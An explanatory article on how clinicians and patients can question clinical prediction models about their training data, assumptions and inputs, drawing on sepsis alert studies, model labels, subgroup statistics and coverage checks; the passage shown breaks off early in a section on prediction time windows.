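# How clinicians and patients can question a clinical AI model about its training data, assumptions and inputs

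## What clinicians and patients want to ask a prediction model

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or patient a prediction, an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient. Older systems apply rules that experts wrote. Many newer ones use a statistical model fitted to the records of past patients, and the user often sees only a percentage or a coloured dot beside a name on the ward list. Some of these tools also let the user question the prediction by looking up whose records the model was fitted to, reading the assumptions behind the prediction, or changing an input to see how the prediction changes.

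Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues, is a common target for such models because early recognition can save lives and the condition looks different from one patient to the next. Clinicians who receive the models' alerts are often unimpressed. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports a survey in which 42 of 80 trainees found both their hospital system's sepsis alert and its accompanying advisor tool unhelpful. Of the 67 who criticised at least one of the two, three quarters complained of alerts for patients who clearly did not have sepsis.

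A clinician may also think a model's risk estimate is too low. Suppose a physician has just seen a 70-year-old man with a chest infection. His heart rate is 100 and his lactate, a blood value that tends to rise in severe sepsis, is 2.0 mmol/L. The software puts his risk of sepsis at 25% and raises no alarm, but she thinks he looks worse than that. She has to decide whether to change her mind or discount the estimate.

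Whether a model's score is meaningful for a particular patient depends partly on whose data the model learned from. If the developers used only intensive-care patients, a low score on a general ward may mean little. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 17 clinicians who worked with a live warning score for deteriorating patients. One physician said that if the training data had come only from intensive care, they would consider the tool valid only there. Information about where, when and from whom developers collected the data, and how they labelled the outcomes, is called training-data provenance.

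She may also want to know what period the 25% risk of sepsis covers, and whether it applies with or without the treatment he is getting now. She may ask whether anyone measured the lactate tonight, or whether the software filled a gap in the record with an estimated value (imputation) so that the model could run. An assumption is a condition that must hold for a prediction to have its stated meaning, and a good interface shows it. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) cites a case where users missed an assumption. The INFLUENCE tool estimates the risk that breast cancer returns in patients who have already completed curative treatment, but people used it to choose the primary treatment, and the resulting recommendations were inadequate.

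The lactate sample may be six hours old. To find out what the risk would be if the value is now 3.0, she needs a what-if query, in which the user changes one or more inputs and the model recomputes its prediction.

### How a risk model arrives at its number

The man's 25% comes from a fictional model, simple enough to work by hand. Nobody fitted it to data and nobody should use it on a patient. It takes three inputs and adds them up with weights:

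z = −7.0 + 0.03 × age + 0.9 × lactate + 0.02 × heart rate

It then squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For this patient z = −7.0 + 2.1 + 1.8 + 2.0 = −1.1, which gives p = 0.25.

In a real model of this form, the weights come from training. Developers gather records of past patients, label each by whether the patient had the outcome, and use software to search for the weights that make the predicted risks match what happened as closely as possible. They then check the model on patients they left out of training. Running the model on a new patient requires only the arithmetic above. More complicated models replace the weighted sum with hundreds of decision trees or a neural network, but they are also trained and checked before being run on new patients.

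Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, built a model to warn of decompensation, the sudden worsening of chronic heart failure, from seven laboratory values. Their data came from 118 patients at one German university hospital, and cleaning left 173 usable observations. An observation counted as decompensation if it was noted in the medical record and the patient had received furosemide, a drug that removes fluid. The team trained the model on 70% of the data, kept 15% for validation and tested it on the last 15%, where it was right 90% of the time. That test set can hold only about 26 observations, so one more mistake would have lowered the accuracy by nearly four percentage points. The team built the model to produce realistic screens for an interview study and call it inadequate for clinical use. A user who saw only "90% accurate" could not know this,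 which is a fair argument for letting users ask how a model was developed.

The model triggers an alarm when a patient's risk passes a threshold. In the fictional sepsis model the threshold is 40%, so the man with a 25% risk doesn't trigger one. Somebody has to choose that threshold, because it can't be derived from the data alone. Lowering it to 20% would trigger an alarm for him, but also for many patients who will never develop sepsis, while raising it to 60% would reduce the number of alarms but miss more patients who do. The heart-failure prototype sends an alert above 67% by default, and its designers made the setting adjustable because clinicians who get too many alarms start ignoring them.

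### Fixed explanations and interfaces that answer

Much of the clinical software that explains its predictions does so with a fixed display. For the man on the ward, it might list what each input added to z: age 2.1, heart rate 2.0, lactate 1.8. Feature attribution, most commonly done with SHAP, is a more careful version that scores how much each input contributed to one prediction. The physician can see from such a list what went into the prediction, but she can't see whether the stale lactate matters unless she does the logistic arithmetic herself. An interface that accepts queries does it for her. When she changes the lactate from 2.0 to 3.0, z rises to −0.2 and the risk to 45%, which is above the alarm threshold, so she has a reason to repeat the blood test.

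Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) built both a fixed and an interactive display for treating sepsis in intensive care, described in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*. Their data covered 30,398 patients from one American academic medical centre, and they used half of them for training. For a new patient, the software finds the 100 most similar cases and counts how many died or later needed drugs that raise blood pressure. The fixed display shows that single risk. In the interactive display, the physician picks a treatment plan and the software recalculates the risk from the similar patients who received it.

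Letting users ask their own questions can expose gaps in the data that a fixed display can hide, because users tend to ask about unusual options, for which there is less data. The interactive version gave no recommendation when fewer than 10 of the 100 similar patients had received the chosen plan, and some physicians found that this happened for exactly the options that interested them. One physician thought the interface could be the most useful of those offered, except that it "never really provided an answer". Giving a recommendation based on so few patients would have been more satisfying for users, but probably worse than giving none.

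Most of the components needed to answer a physician's questions already exist in some interface. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers on interfaces for health professionals and found screens that showed, among other things, the size and source of the dataset, a description of the task, and charts of how the predicted risk changes as one input varies. One of the 12 health professionals interviewed for the paper liked the idea of placing such a chart above a plot of the training data, because the sparse regions would show where to trust the model less. Two others warned that many colleagues would not be able to read it.

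### Trust, and what people do

Developers and researchers often justify these interfaces by saying that they build trust. Trust here means a user's stated willingness to depend on the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance means whether the user follows or overrides the system's output. Trust and reliance can differ, since a physician may rate a tool highly on a questionnaire but ignore its alarm. Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is overriding it when it is right.

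Higher trust is therefore not a success in itself. Imagine that a sepsis alarm is wrong for 20 patients in every 100, and that an experienced physician judging alone is wrong for 15. If a new explanation screen leads her to follow the alarm every time, her trust score rises, but so do her errors, from 15 to 20. For a novice who would have been wrong for 30, the same rise in trust would cut errors to 20. The questionnaire would not show the difference between the two cases. Something like this may already have happened. Haas and colleagues describe an earlier study in which radiologists who saw heatmap explanations diagnosed more accurately than those who saw none, yet overruled the system's mistakes less often.

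The way clinicians come to trust a model is another reason for caution. In the interviews by Schwartz and colleagues, clinicians mostly judged the warning score by whether it agreed with their own impression of the patient. They trusted it more when it agreed and less when it disagreed, though some disregarded a mismatch because the score was only one piece of information among many. This is a natural way to test a tool, but it would lead a nurse to fully trust a score that always agreed with her, even though she would learn nothing new from it.

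It is harder to say what "wrong" means when the output is a probability. If the man with a 25% score turns out to have sepsis, the model has not failed, since about one in four patients with that score should have it. Over-reliance is much easier to count when the output is yes or no, and Sivaraman and colleagues point out that studies of reliance often use simplified tasks with a short list of possible answers.

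### What clinicians say they want to know

The most direct evidence comes from the Netherlands, where between August and November 2024 Mingels interviewed eight clinicians and eight people who develop or implement medical AI. Participants described what they wanted to know about a model, then commented on three ways of documenting one: a Model Card (a short structured document on a model's purpose, data, performance and limits), a version for clinicians called Model Facts, and TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for scientific papers.

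Most participants wanted above all to compare their patient with the patients in the model's training data. Clinicians asked where the data came from, how many patients there were, and whom the developers had excluded. One gave pregnancy and a body-mass index over 30 as examples of exclusions that a busy doctor would overlook. Another asked whether a model would still suit a patient with N2 cancer (more extensive spread to the lymph nodes) if everyone in the training data had been N1. With a general description of the dataset, readers have to make these comparisons themselves, so some participants suggested an interactive comparison.

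Clinicians were less satisfied with figures on performance. The usual figure, the area under the curve (AUC), measures how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. Clinicians knew the term but could not tell from it whether a prediction was good enough to act on. They preferred error rates at the threshold where they would have to decide. The AI experts also wanted an uncertainty band on each prediction, so that unusual cases would stand out.

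The experts disagreed about warnings. Some wanted the software to block predictions for patients outside the model's scope, but several clinicians objected that the scope was theirs to judge, and few people liked pop-ups. Nobody had much time to read. The first page of Model Facts was the most popular sample, even though it lacked the exclusions and the number of patients that the same people had called essential. They asked for a short summary inside the clinical software, with the detail one click away.

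Mingels's evidence is limited because only 8 of the 26 clinicians she invited took part, all from specialised or academic centres, and she showed everyone the three documents in the same order. She also asked people what information they would like, which invites a long list. Schwartz and colleagues interviewed people who had a score running on their own wards, and none asked for an accuracy figure unprompted. In *Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging*, most of the 19 clinicians who answered a questionnaire ranked explainability first among the things that make a system trustworthy, ahead of large datasets and the traceability of data. People repeatedly say they want to know about the data, but how highly they rank it seems to depend on who asks and how.

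In the cardiovascular study by Haas and colleagues, twelve cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist each looked at one real patient case with three static explanations of the prediction for that patient: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactual explanations (small changes to the inputs, found by the software, that would have given a different prediction), and a one-line rule called an Anchor. Twelve of the 15 ranked the bar chart first, mainly because they could take it in at a glance, but they also wanted it to show normal ranges beside the values and changes over time. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little to him, but that he would telephone the patient if the risk rose tenfold.

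The counterfactual table was the closest of the displays to a what-if query. Several participants valued seeing how a different laboratory value would change the risk, but others worried that a colleague might take a scenario with higher haemoglobin as a reason to give a blood transfusion. Six of the 15 at first misread the rows, which were separate scenarios, as one patient's progress over time. Eight wanted a combination of the displays, typically the bar chart by default with the scenarios available for doubtful cases. Participants saw only pictures, so the study cannot show what they would have asked if they had been able to type into the table.

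*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians who had received no proper training on a tool taught themselves by entering different values and watching the output. The paper is a second analysis of the same 16 Dutch interviews, so it is not independent support for the first. One clinician described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old, to account for fitness, which the tool had no input for. In the fictional sepsis model, with lactate and heart rate as before, that edit would lower the predicted risk from 31% to 25%. But 25% is the risk for an ordinary 70-year-old. The clinician would be guessing that a fit 80-year-old has the same risk, and recomputing can't check that guess.

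Questions about a model's assumptions are clearest when clinicians disagree over what it should predict. Sivaraman and colleagues had 25 physicians in specialist training think aloud as they worked through four difficult sepsis cases, three of them with an AI display. One physician thought the display should show the risk of death, since nothing else matters if the patient dies. Another rarely thought about such patients in those terms and wanted to know how to get them off blood-pressure drugs, which even an accurate risk of death would not show.

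### Who is asking

A physician on a night shift, with only a few minutes for a patient, can repeat a blood test or re-examine the patient, but she cannot audit a dataset. Mingels and colleagues report that most of the clinicians in the Dutch interviews said they lacked the expertise or resources to assess a system independently, and relied on its developers and their hospital's review boards to have done so. One complained that European medical-device rules include no real clinical validation step comparable to the successive trial phases that a new drug must pass.

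Unlike the physician, a hospital committee deciding whether to buy the tool has weeks, can demand documents from the vendor, and can run the model on last year's admissions and count the errors. The committee needs to know whether the model was trained on patients like those the hospital serves, while the physician needs to know whether it was trained on patients like one particular man. The answers can differ, because a model that suits the hospital on average may have been trained on hardly anyone like him. Lengthy documentation that helps the committee may be useless to the physician at the bedside.

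The patient has less technical background than either, and usually more time and more at stake. He also knows things the record may lack, such as whether he took his tablets this morning. Sheng and colleagues left tools for patients out of their review because the design goals differ so much from those of tools for professionals. But *A qualitative Interview Study Investigating Patient, Health Professional, and Developer Perspectives* reports that patients are also interested in more detail about model predictions.

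## Showing whose data the model learned from

The Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems supplies with its electronic health-record software, recalculates each inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on their own patients. Their 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

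The model raised alerts in 6,971 of those stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, so about one alert in eight was correct. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported Epic's objection that the researchers had picked a low alert threshold. A low threshold could explain the false alarms, but the model would have missed even more patients with a higher one, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

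Epic developed its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Wong and colleagues. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blamed the model's inaccuracy on the way Epic had labelled the outcomes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic counted as sepsis whatever hospitals had billed as sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals and even departments. Epic also set the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics.

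Suppose a patient has been getting worse since the morning and his physician orders antibiotics at 2 p.m. In training data labelled this way, his sepsis began at 2 p.m. If everyone had missed it, he might not count as a case at all. The model also used antibiotics as an input. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list this among the possible reasons for its poor results. A physician who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards is little help to her.

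The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to the one in official US statistics, and left out scores from patients the model had flagged only after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong; the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently. But a hospital that saw only the AUC on the model's information sheet couldn't have known how much the definition mattered.

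*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* supports the Michigan finding. It pooled three studies of the model, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and found an AUC of 0.65. The results varied between hospitals by far more than chance would explain.

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as trained locally, on an outcome defined by the international Sepsis-3 criteria instead of billing codes. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the new version on its own past patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. The study cannot show whether the better labels or the local data caused the improvement, because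 Epic also changed the type of model and no site ran the new version untuned. The labels are still imperfect. The researchers counted an infection only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics, which leaves out any sepsis that nobody treated.

The new version's training data differ from one hospital to the next, and so does the meaning of a score. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set its alarm at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A score of 25 would then set off the alarm at Michigan but not at Emory, so a nurse who moved between them would need to know which hospital's patients the score was based on. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

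### A label for the whole dataset

The simplest way to show where a model came from is a one-page label. Sendak, Gao and colleagues proposed one in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts* (2020), after a near miss. A team had built a model to predict, at admission, whether a patient would die during the hospital stay. They meant it to prompt early conversations about palliative care and treatment goals. Then someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

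An earlier model, trained on the records of patients with pneumonia, rated those who also had asthma as less likely to die. They were less likely to die because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. Using the low score to keep such a patient out of intensive care would have removed the reason the score was low. The team working on the mortality model remembered this case, and *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, which reports tests of the model, includes an early one-page fact sheet that warns against using a low score in this way.

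The result was the Model Facts label, which has seven sections and borrows its layout from food and medicine labels. Suppose the fictional sepsis model that gave the 70-year-old man a 25% risk had been fitted to real admissions. A short label for it might look like this.

| Section of the label | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model name, locale and version | Ward sepsis score, Northside Hospital, version 1.2 |
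| Summary | Estimates the risk of sepsis in adult ward patients |
| Mechanism of risk score calculation | Weighted sum of age, lactate and heart rate, fitted to 12,000 adult admissions to two city hospitals, 2017–2019 |
| Validation and performance | At the 40% alarm threshold, catches 560 of 840 sepsis cases (67%) |
| Uses and directions | A prompt to re-examine adults on general wards |
| Warnings | Not for intensive care. Not for use after a first episode of sepsis. Never start treatment automatically |
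| Other information | Link to the published study |

The warnings follow those that Sendak and colleagues wrote for their example, a sepsis model. Sendak and colleagues point out that publications about models rarely discuss warnings or directions for use. Like the clinicians in the Dutch interviews, they think the AUC does not help clinicians decide how to act on an alert.

The label has no section on data, so a reader has to pick out the relevant facts. The physician can judge from the sites whether the patients in the data resemble hers. The dates are just as useful. Data from 2017 to 2019 include nobody with COVID-19, so the man's chest infection may be a kind that the model wasn't trained on.

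Rules about who entered the dataset can matter more than its size. For their sepsis displays, Sivaraman and colleagues included only people who had stayed in intensive care for at least 12 hours and had received both antibiotics and laboratory cultures within a day of each other. They also dropped the part of each record after doctors had switched to comfort care. These are sensible choices, but a physician treating someone who has just arrived should know that the comparison group excludes anyone who died or left intensive care within the first 12 hours.

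The invented label omits the age, sex and ethnicity of the 12,000 patients, although Sendak and colleagues say that users may need the demographics of the training data even before a full publication exists. It also omits the method used to decide that 840 of them had sepsis. The second omission looks worse after the Epic case, and it is easy to overlook because "840 sepsis cases" sounds like a plain fact.

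Computer scientists had already proposed documents of this kind for general use. Sendak and colleagues cite model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019 to accompany any trained model. Datasheets document datasets instead of models. According to *Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021), a datasheet covers why and how someone created the dataset, what it contains, what it is for, and who distributes and maintains it. Datasheets are meant for developers choosing data for a new system, so they include a lot that a clinician doesn't need. US certification rules later required health-record software to give users access to similar facts, called source attributes, about decision-support tools.

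A label also has to be local and current. Sendak and colleagues compare it to the charts of antibiotic resistance that hospitals keep for their own patients, and they want a new label whenever a model moves to a new setting. The second Epic model would therefore need one label per health system. The researchers also acknowledged that their design was untested and a starting point for discussion. Duke University's innovation institute, where they worked, later used it, and *Accelerating health system innovation* describes Model Facts sheets as part of the institute's machine-learning projects.

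Someone has to fill in the label, and the physician can't check what they wrote. Curcin (2016), in *Embedding data provenance into the Learning Health System to facilitate reproducible research*, argues that reports written by hand from notes and assorted software files leave room for mistakes and omissions. He proposes that software automatically record each step as a graph of the data, the operations performed on them, and the people or programs responsible. An auditor could then trace a figure such as "840 sepsis cases" back to the query that produced it. No one would read such a graph on a ward round, but a hospital committee could use it to check a vendor's label.

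### Whether readers use what a label tells them

Anik and Bunt adapted the datasheet for ordinary users. Their display groups facts about a dataset under five headings: how it was collected, the demographics of the people in it, recommended uses, potential issues, and general information. Under each heading, users can open a question, such as how the data were labelled, and read a short answer. In a first round of interviews, 17 people looked at a draft. They rated the questions about who had created, funded and maintained the dataset as not very useful, so the researchers cut those questions.

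In the main study, 27 people used the display with four imaginary systems. The training data for two of them, which made bail decisions and recognised facial expressions, had obvious flaws such as small samples, lopsided demographics and known problems. The data for the other two, which handled university admissions and recognised speakers, were fairly balanced. After each system, participants filled in a trust questionnaire scored from 6 to 42. The median score was 31.0 for the systems with balanced data and 26.5 for those with flawed data, a statistically significant difference.

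Trust fell when the data were bad, as one would want. People with no background in computing did not differ significantly from those who had studied machine learning, though with 8 to 10 people in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference. The flaws were also easy to spot, and none of the systems was medical. The same two systems always had the flawed data, so some of the difference in trust may reflect unease about software that recommends bail. Every participant saw the display, so the study cannot show whether people would have trusted the systems more or less without it.

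Time is another obstacle. Participants spent about 31 minutes on the four displays and questionnaires, or nearly eight minutes per system, and a physician on a night shift will not spend that long.

Five of the 27 said the mere presence of the explanation made them trust the system more, because somebody had made the effort to be open. Openness is a reasonable basis for trusting a company, but it doesn't show whether the data are good. The other 22 said their trust depended on the explanation's content, and one remarked that honesty about poor specifications doesn't make the specifications good.

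When asked what had influenced them most, 18 of the 27 participants named the demographics. Two of the participants with machine-learning experience described looking for people like themselves. One imagined an Indian applicant who has just been rejected by a university and finds that only 1% of the training data came from Indians. Clinicians in the Dutch interviews similarly wanted to ask whether the training data represented people like their patients, which is hard to tell from a label for the whole dataset.

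### Counts for patients of the same kind

An interface can let the user drill down from the whole dataset to a subgroup. Suppose the man with the chest infection is also on dialysis. The physician opens the figures for the fictional model and filters the 840 sepsis cases. There are 450 men, 110 of them in their seventies, and 9 of those on dialysis. The model caught 6 of the 9. (Each patient's score has to come from a version of the model fitted without him, or the figures will flatter it.)

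Six of 9 and 560 of 840 are both 67%, but 9 patients are too few to show whether the model works as well for men like him as for everyone else. If the model had missed one more of the 9, the rate would have been 56%, and if it had caught one more, 78%. If the screen showed only percentages, she would probably conclude that the model works equally well for both groups.

A 95% interval shows how much room is left for chance. To find the lower end, one looks for the true catch rate p at which the model would catch 6 or more of 9 patients only 2.5% of the time:

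Σ (k = 6 to 9) C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k) = 0.025

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients from 9. The solution, p = 0.30, is the lower end of the range. The upper end is 0.93, the rate at which the model would catch 6 or fewer of the 9 only 2.5% of the time. So the model might catch anywhere from 30% to 93% of such patients. For the full 840 cases, the same calculation gives a range of 63% to 70%.

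The interface should therefore show the count beside the rate. "6 of 9" takes up little space, and a physician who has never heard of a confidence interval can see that 9 patients are not many. The interval can be one click away. Narrowing it to about ten percentage points either side would take about 85 sepsis cases. If 7% of admitted men in their seventies on dialysis developed sepsis, a hospital would need about 1,200 such admissions to reach that number, and few hospitals will have that many.

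Real datasets shrink just as quickly when divided into subgroups. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the four health systems in the 2026 Epic study, Wong and colleagues had 103,818 encounters, of which 1,850 involved sepsis. Only 756 encounters were in the "other race" category, and 7 of those involved sepsis. If the model had caught 4 of the 7, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 18% to 90%. The category also combines American Indian, Middle Eastern, Pacific Islander, multiracial and other patients, so a patient from one of these groups couldn't see how many similar patients the data included.

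The researchers checked the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and saw no group for which it did clearly better or worse than the group's sepsis rate would predict. That is fairly reassuring for Black patients at MetroHealth, with 560 cases, but it means very little for the 7 patients in the "other" category, because the check could easily have missed a serious failure in so small a group.

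She could widen the filter to everyone on dialysis, which might give her 60 cases instead of 9, but these would include 40-year-old women. She would have to decide whether they are similar enough, because the software can't make that medical judgement. She could also try one filter after another until something looks alarming. Even if the model worked equally well for everyone, about one subgroup in 20 would appear to differ from the overall rate by chance. An interface that makes filtering easy should probably show how many filters the user has tried.

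### Checking whether one patient fits the data

Filters use a few traits at a time. A coverage check tests whether the current patient resembles the patients in the training data on all the model's inputs together. One common version calculates the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the patient is from the average patient, allowing for how much each input varies and which inputs tend to rise and fall together:

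D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of the patient's inputs, μ is the list of averages in the training data, and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how the inputs vary singly and in pairs. With only two inputs, the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

where a and b are the patient's distances from the two averages, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the inputs.

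This example ignores age and assumes that lactate in the training data averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and heart rate averages 90 with a standard deviation of 15. It also assumes a correlation of 0.5 between them, since very sick patients tend to have both a high lactate and a fast pulse. For the man with a lactate of 2.0 and a heart rate of 100, a = 0.25 and b = 0.67. His D is 0.67, so he is very typical of the patients in the training data.

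Suppose two sicker patients of the same age both have a lactate of 3.4, but one has a heart rate of 120 and the other 60. Both are two standard deviations from the average on each input. Because a high lactate tends to come with a fast pulse, the first patient's D is 2.3 and the second's is 4.0. If the inputs roughly follow a bell curve, about 95% of training patients have a D below 2.45, so the check would warn about the second patient but not the first.

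The warning could be valuable here because the patient with the slow pulse may be taking a beta blocker, a heart drug that keeps the pulse down even in severe infection. The fictional model has no information about the drug and puts his risk at 35%, below the alarm threshold, while the patient with the fast pulse gets 64%. A note that the data contain hardly anyone with this combination would give the physician a reason to ignore the 35% estimate.

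The Mahalanobis distance treats the training data as a single cloud around an average, which isn't always true. If half the patients came from general wards and half from intensive care, someone midway between the two groups would be close to the average while resembling nobody. A nearest-neighbour check avoids this by averaging the distance to the k most similar training patients:

d(x) = (1/k) × Σ (i = 1 to k) ‖x − xᵢ‖

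The software calculates the same number for every training patient and warns the user when the new patient's number is higher than, say, 95% of theirs. The cut-off is a choice, like the alarm threshold. A 95% cut-off would trigger a warning for about one in 20 patients who are just like those in the training data, and clinicians who already dislike pop-ups would soon start closing it without reading it.

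The nearest-neighbour distance also depends on units. If a laboratory reports lactate in mg/dL instead of mmol/L, the numbers are nine times as large, and lactate will outweigh the other inputs. Developers normally rescale the inputs first, but in doing so they decide how much each input should count.

Neither check accounts for anything outside its inputs. The fictional model uses age, lactate and heart rate, so the man on dialysis passes easily, even though the data contain only 9 sepsis cases like his. The developers could add dialysis, kidney function, medication and many other items to the check. But as the list grows, every patient becomes unusual in some respect, and the distances become less useful for telling patients apart.

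Even a patient who is typical of the training data can get a bad prediction. The pneumonia data presumably included many people with asthma, so a coverage check would not have flagged a new patient with asthma. The problem was the link between the inputs and the outcome, which came from care that the new patient might not receive. Similarly, a coverage check on the first Epic model could have shown that Michigan's patients resembled those in Epic's training data, but it would not have revealed the problem with the billing codes.

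The coverage check can also warn against a prediction that the physician should act on. A man of 70 with a lactate of 12 and a heart rate of 140 is far outside the usual range, and the fictional model gives him a risk above 99%. The check would warn the physician not to rely on that estimate, even though she should be treating him.

### Showing similar past patients

Software can display the similar patients themselves instead of reducing resemblance to a distance. Clinicians are used to reasoning from similar patients, and Sheng and colleagues found that comparing a patient's data with a cohort's was a recurring design in clinical interfaces. *AutoPrognosis 2.0* describes a toolkit for building clinical prediction models. The toolkit includes SimplEx, a method that explains a prediction with examples of similar patients.

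The hard part is deciding which patients count as similar. Sivaraman and colleagues used a neural network to do this for their sepsis displays. They described each patient in four-hour steps by demographics, past diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results and treatments, then corrupted these records and trained the network to restore them. To do this well, a network has to learn which facts tend to go together, and as a result it places patients with similar records close to each other in an abstract space. The 100 patients nearest to the new one in that space were the comparison group.

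This means the developers don't have to weight the inputs by hand, but also that nobody can explain in a sentence why two patients are neighbours. One of the displays partly compensated by listing up to three features that the patient shared most consistently with the 100 patients, and the features on which she differed most from them.

The differences influenced the physicians, but the researchers observed no influence from the shared features. For one woman in her sixties, the display highlighted a history of heart-valve disease, although a recent ultrasound had found none. Four of the five physicians who saw this spent extra time assessing her heart and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians who had no AI display for her chose to give more than a litre of fluid. Nobody can tell from the study which group was right, but the display had made its users look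 more closely at something relevant.

Another display showed how often past clinicians had given each treatment to the 100 similar patients, but not how those patients had fared. One physician had been inclined to stop intravenous fluids and give a diuretic (a drug that removes fluid), but saw that "pretty much nobody did that" and looked for another way to deal with the excess fluid. When past clinicians had been divided, some physicians took this to mean that there was no single right answer and felt freer to follow their usual practice.

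The AI display may have influenced physicians partly by naming an option. For a man in his seventies, every version of the display mentioned diuretics, and 12 of the 19 physicians who saw a display considered giving them, compared with one of the six who didn't. This effect varied little with what the display showed about diuretics.

The treatment most clinicians chose is also a weak guide to what works. All the neighbours came from one medical centre. When the researchers joined ward rounds in four other hospitals, they found that practice varied widely between intensive-care units of the same hospital system. A physician elsewhere who sees that 70 of 100 similar patients received fluids may be looking at a local habit.

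Adding outcomes makes the display more tempting to rely on and harder to interpret. One physician chose diuretics for the man in his seventies after comparing the predicted risk of death with and without them among similar patients. But doctors usually give diuretics later in sepsis, to patients who have already survived the worst of it. Those patients would do better on average even if the drug had no effect. The comparison can also include very few patients. At the software's minimum of 10 patients per plan, 4 deaths would give a 95% interval for the risk of death of 12% to 74%.

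Every patient has 100 nearest neighbours, however far away they are, so always using the nearest 100 can also bring in poor matches. The researchers wanted difficult test cases and chose ones that their network rated as unusual, so the physicians probably saw looser matches than they would for a routine patient. A coverage check would help by showing on the screen how close the 100 are compared with a typical patient's neighbours.

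## Stating what a prediction takes for granted

A physician may misread a prediction if the screen doesn't show what the prediction assumes, even when the patient closely resembles those in the training data. *Risk-based decision making* (2023) lists what developers need to define before they build a model to guide treatment, including the patients and care setting, when people will use the prediction, the outcome and the time period. Most of these can be shown on the screen in a few words.

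### What the model predicts

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so software helps choose who gets in. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used commercial algorithm of this kind, comparing its scores with the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the score where the programme selected patients automatically, the Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and the White patients 3.8.

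The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, without using race, and its users took cost as a stand-in for need. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year because they received less care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. Removing this gap would raise the Black share of the automatically selected patients from 17.7% to an estimated 46.5%.

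An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem, since the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The researchers then trained their own models on the same hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the outcome was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year.

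Cost made some sense as the thing to predict, because saving money was one of the programme's aims. But a doctor who reads "high-risk score" will probably think of illness. The screen should say "predicted medical spending next year", and the doctor should be able to ask what else happened to past patients with that score, such as how many conditions they had and how often they needed emergency care. If the developers also trained a model on illness, the interface could show both rankings, so that doctors can take a second look at patients who rank high on illness but low on cost.

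Doctors did little to correct the bias. The programme asked primary-care doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th percentile, and gave them extra information from the patients' records. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9%. The study didn't test whether doctors would have chosen differently if the screen had shown that the score predicted cost.

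*Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints the study alongside an essay by Kusner and Loftus. Kusner and Loftus argue that developers need to state clearly their assumptions about things they could not observe. If the data don't include access to care, for instance, developers should work out how it might affect costs.

### When the prediction starts and ends

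In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman (2026) interviewed Australian intensive-care clinicians about a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient will set off the hospital's early-warning score. That description includes both the period and the outcome. The outcome is another alarm, which is not quite the same as harm to the patient.

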